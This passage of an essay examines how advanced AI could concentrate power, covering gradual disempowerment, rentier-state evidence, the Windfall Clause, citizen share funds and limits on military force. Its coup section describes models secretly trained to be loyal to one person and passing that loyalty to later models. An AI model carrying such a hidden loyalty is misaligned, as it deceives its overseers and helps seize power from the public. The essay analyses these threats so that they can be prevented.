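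The drift could stop at "relative disempowerment", in which people live comfortably on dividends or state payments but have little say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems bid up the price of land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. Political resistance might prevent either outcome, but companies that profit from automation could use some of those profits to influence politics and public opinion.

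*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption may not hold, because people who lose their jobs will still have votes for some time and could use them to slow automation.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about deliberate seizures of power, which could take months instead of decades. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people. In December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament, but many of the soldiers were slow to act, and lawmakers voted the order down within hours. A leader whose soldiers and officials were AI systems might not face that problem.

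Davidson and his co-authors identify three dangers. A leader could replace people who might refuse an order with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at a developer could train a model to be secretly loyal to him, and the model might pass that loyalty on to later models it helps build. Or a few people could have sole access to systems that plan and hack better than anyone else's. The controller of an AI company would be unusually well placed to do all three.

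A well-meaning controller makes the most difference in Drago and Laine's account, because he keeps his power and can choose to share the proceeds. In the drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe, his good intentions may make little difference if less scrupulous competitors overtake him. The public also needs protection against a coup, whether by him or by anyone who could take his place.

### Evidence from oil states

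In political science, a rentier state is one whose government gets most of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its people. Such a government gains little from a productive population, so rentier states offer a partial test of the argument.

Autocrats with similar resource income can treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each had resource income of a little over $8,000 a person each year. An autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Deaths of young children in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by how much each elite feared being overthrown. On that view, Omanis got clinics because they could threaten the sultan, and AI surveillance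 might remove such a threat.

Researchers disagree about whether oil harms democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that such comparisons mix the effects of oil with those of other differences between countries. They followed countries over time, in some cases from 1800, and found that they did not tend to become less democratic as their resource income grew.

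Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm began only in the 1970s. Before then foreign companies kept much of the profit, but many governments later nationalised their oil industries and collected the money themselves. If they are right, the harm depends on who receives the income. If an AI company keeps its profits, the government still depends on ordinary taxpayers, at least while they have wages to tax. The government depends on them less if it captures those profits itself.

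Norway collected oil revenue and remained democratic. It saved much of the money in a national fund, which Drago and Laine put at more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per Norwegian. But Norway had an honest civil service, working courts and a critical press before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not.

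Norway's government has always needed its people, which makes the country a weaker counterexample than it looks. Oil provides about 30% of the state's revenue, and most adults have jobs and pay tax. Even Saudi Arabia, which gets about 75% of its revenue from oil, needs people to staff its army and ministries. No government has yet been able to replace its taxpayers, soldiers and officials all at once, so there is no example of what happens when one can.

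### How far people have lost their leverage

AI has not replaced most labour so far. According to Kulveit and colleagues, workers have received around 60% of American national income for over a century. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found no widespread displacement in the August 2026 update to their *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* study. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This fits Drago and Laine's prediction that companies would begin by hiring fewer juniors, though it does not show that they will later replace everyone else.

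O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, trace much of the disagreement about the future to an assumption about whether new jobs will replace old ones. Many economists expect that they will, as they did after the Industrial Revolution, while many AI researchers expect systems that can do nearly any mental task, including the new jobs. The argument that controllers will no longer depend on the public holds only if the researchers are right, and probably only if there are capable robots too.

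#### Customers

Owners might not need people even as customers, though consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy. Suppose an owner gives people $100, which they spend on his products, and the products cost him $60 in energy and materials. He gets his $100 back but is $60 worse off, so he would do better to use the energy and materials himself. Drago and Laine think companies could trade mainly with one another and serve their owners' projects, such as settling Mars.

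Until then, many companies will depend on consumers and will suffer if wages collapse. Each would like its customers to have money but would prefer that someone else provide it. A government could solve this by taxing all of them, and O'Neill and colleagues argue that mass unemployment would require redistribution partly to keep up demand. Retailers and food companies might support such a tax, but they would lose influence if companies that sell to other companies came to dominate the economy.

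#### Taxes and seizure

Governments already struggle to tax companies whose assets cannot move. Chiocchetti and Moreau-Kastler (2025), in *The Global Allocation of Extractive Windfalls*, found that multinational oil, gas and mining companies book a third of their profits in countries where extraction does not take place. In a policy brief on the same research, they doubt that the global minimum tax is enough to protect this tax revenue. They think special taxes on windfall profits can help if paired with strong anti-avoidance rules.

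An AI company can move its profits more easily than a mining company can, because a subsidiary in almost any country can own its software. Its data centres are much harder to move. A government could tax their electricity or computing power, and could seize them if the company refused to pay. But it might then have the chips without the trained model or the engineers to run it. Countries without data centres or AI companies would have little to tax or seize, and Drago and Laine doubt that richer states would extend payments to foreigners.

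Taxing AI successfully also leaves a political problem, because the government would have money for its citizens but would no longer need their work to raise it. A democracy with fair elections might share the money well, as Norway has. An autocracy's rulers would choose whether to share it or keep it, as the rulers of Oman and Equatorial Guinea did.

#### Controllers without shares

The argument does not seem to apply to Anthropic's trustees, who hold no shares and gain nothing by neglecting people. If all controllers were like them, the fifth step would fail. But competition can still lead to the same result. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist the pressure to replace people to lose out to those who don't. A company that gave away half its profits would have less to spend on computers than a rival that kept all its profits, and could fall behind.

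A trustee whose company had a secure lead could treat the public generously without losing that lead. But the public would be relying entirely on her character, because the company would no longer lose staff, customers or revenue by neglecting people. She would also depend on fewer people. If the founders could remove her and the public could not, she would have more reason to please the founders.

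Employees would lose their leverage as well. OpenAI's staff forced Sam Altman's return in 2023 by threatening to quit, which worked because nobody else could do their jobs. If AI systems could do those jobs, a board would no longer have to give in to such a threat. That would have helped the directors who dismissed Altman, but it would also help a reckless controller whose engineers refused to build something dangerous.

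### The Windfall Clause

Companies could promise to share extreme profits while those profits still look unlikely. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed putting this promise in a binding contract, and a longer report with the same title (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) developed the proposal. *Democratising AI* (2023) places it between philanthropy, which can be inconsistent, and taxation, which may not keep up with such large profits.

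The payments work like income tax bands, except that the bands depend on the size of the world economy. A company would pay nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they assume world output will be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

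| Part of the profit | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| First $268 billion | 0% | Nothing |
| Next $2.412 trillion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| Remaining $2.32 trillion | 20% | $464 billion |
| **Whole $5 trillion** | **9.8%** | **$488.12 billion** |

That would be an enormous donation, but it comes to about $49 a year for each of ten billion people. If the company's profits reached 10% of world output, the payment would rise to roughly $485 a person. A clause on these terms could pay for a great deal of medicine or retraining, but it could not replace most people's wages.

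The promise has a low expected cost if the profits are unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning such profits by 2060 and would then pay $488.12 billion every year. Discounting later payments at 10% a year, they estimate an expected cost of $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They think American courts would allow the promise because of this low expected cost, since judges ask whether a gift was reasonable when the directors promised it.

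Signing gets more expensive as success gets closer. If a company saw a 20% chance that the same payments would begin in about ten years, the expected cost would be around $376 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that companies would become less willing to sign once they expected the profits. Investors who now value AI developers at over a trillion dollars presumably think large profits are fairly likely, so the cheapest time to sign has probably passed.

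Competition may give companies another reason to sign a windfall clause. In the racing model of *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, companies often benefit from signing, and more often when the race is more dangerous. They also rarely want to withdraw after learning how capable their rivals are. But each company has to believe that the others will pay.

A company that owed these sums would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that it might find loopholes, win every lawsuit, or bribe and threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts with wide jurisdiction, making the company pay the other side's legal fees, and giving the organisations that distribute the money a stake in the company. They also suggest giving those organisations access to any AI that might help the company in court, but the company could hold back its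 best system.

Those remedies work only while courts can still make the company obey. A promise can also fail much earlier. OpenAI removed its profit cap in 2025, while it was still losing money. A Windfall Clause would need a counterparty with the right to refuse such a change, preferably one that did not depend on the company for income.

### Public shares in AI companies

The public could own part of an AI company instead of waiting for a donation. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Altman proposed that large companies each year give shares worth 2.5% of their market value to a fund for all adult citizens. A company worth $1.25 trillion would contribute about $31 billion a year, or roughly $120 for each American adult. Companies paying in shares would find it harder to avoid the charge by hiding profits, and the fund would keep gaining if they grew.

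O'Keefe and colleagues considered a version of their clause that pays in shares, but those shares would carry no votes. They acknowledge that the clause shares the profits of advanced AI but not control over it. The same is true of Anthropic's public benefit fund. When the United States government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

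A citizens' fund could be useful even with few votes. It could easily own enough of a listed public benefit corporation to sue directors who neglected their duty to balance interests. Unlike most shareholders, it would have a reason to sue, because it would belong to the people the company might harm. But it would seldom win, because courts give directors so much freedom.

A controller with most of the votes could reduce what the fund receives by never paying a dividend, or by moving valuable business to another company he owns. Minority shareholders can challenge unfair transfers, and the fund could sell shares to raise cash if it found buyers. But a share is a legal claim, so it would be worth little against a company that could ignore the courts.

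Governments can also take the money. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, to about $1,000, and the state's supreme court later ruled that he had the power to do so. The state constitution protected the fund's capital but not the dividend. If a government set up a citizens' fund for AI, the constitution could guarantee the payment itself, though that guarantee would still depend on courts and voters with enough power to defend it.

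Giving each person their own shares would make it harder for a later government to divert the income. But when Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the early 1990s, many who needed cash sold theirs cheaply to insiders. A rule against selling would prevent that, and would matter most for people who had lost their wages. O'Neill and colleagues would go further than public shareholding and treat AI as a commons, a resource that people govern together. The public would then have a say in what AI is for as well as an income from it.

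### Limits on the use of force

Each of these claims to money holds only if nobody can cancel it by force. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want developers to train their models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, and to let outsiders check the models for hidden loyalties. They also want to prevent any one person from having sole use of the most capable systems. The rules have to cover heads of government as well as company controllers, since either could try to take power and they might work together.

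A government could require several independent systems to approve an important military order. If each had a 10% chance of being secretly loyal to the same person, three independent systems would all be loyal to that person 0.1% of the time. If all three came from one developer, or used the same underlying model, the chance could be close to 10%. Buying from competing companies would therefore protect the public better than buying all three from one. People should also approve the most serious orders, because they can refuse for reasons that a model's developer never considered.

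A company can refuse too, as Anthropic did when the American military wanted it to drop its limits on Claude. But a company strong enough to refuse an army may also be able to impose its own wishes, and the army can turn to a competitor. Limits on force need to bind the military and every developer that supplies it, and a legislature and courts need to be able to inspect both.

A regulator that lacks the expertise to understand a company's models might still be able to stop the company. AI systems need chips from a few manufacturers, large buildings and a lot of electricity. A legislature could require a developer to accept inspections before it receives more chips, and a court could order a data centre to shut down. A company that makes its own chips, generates its own power and guards its sites with its own machines would be much harder to stop. The law should therefore require chip production,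 power generation and site security to have separate owners before one company controls all three.
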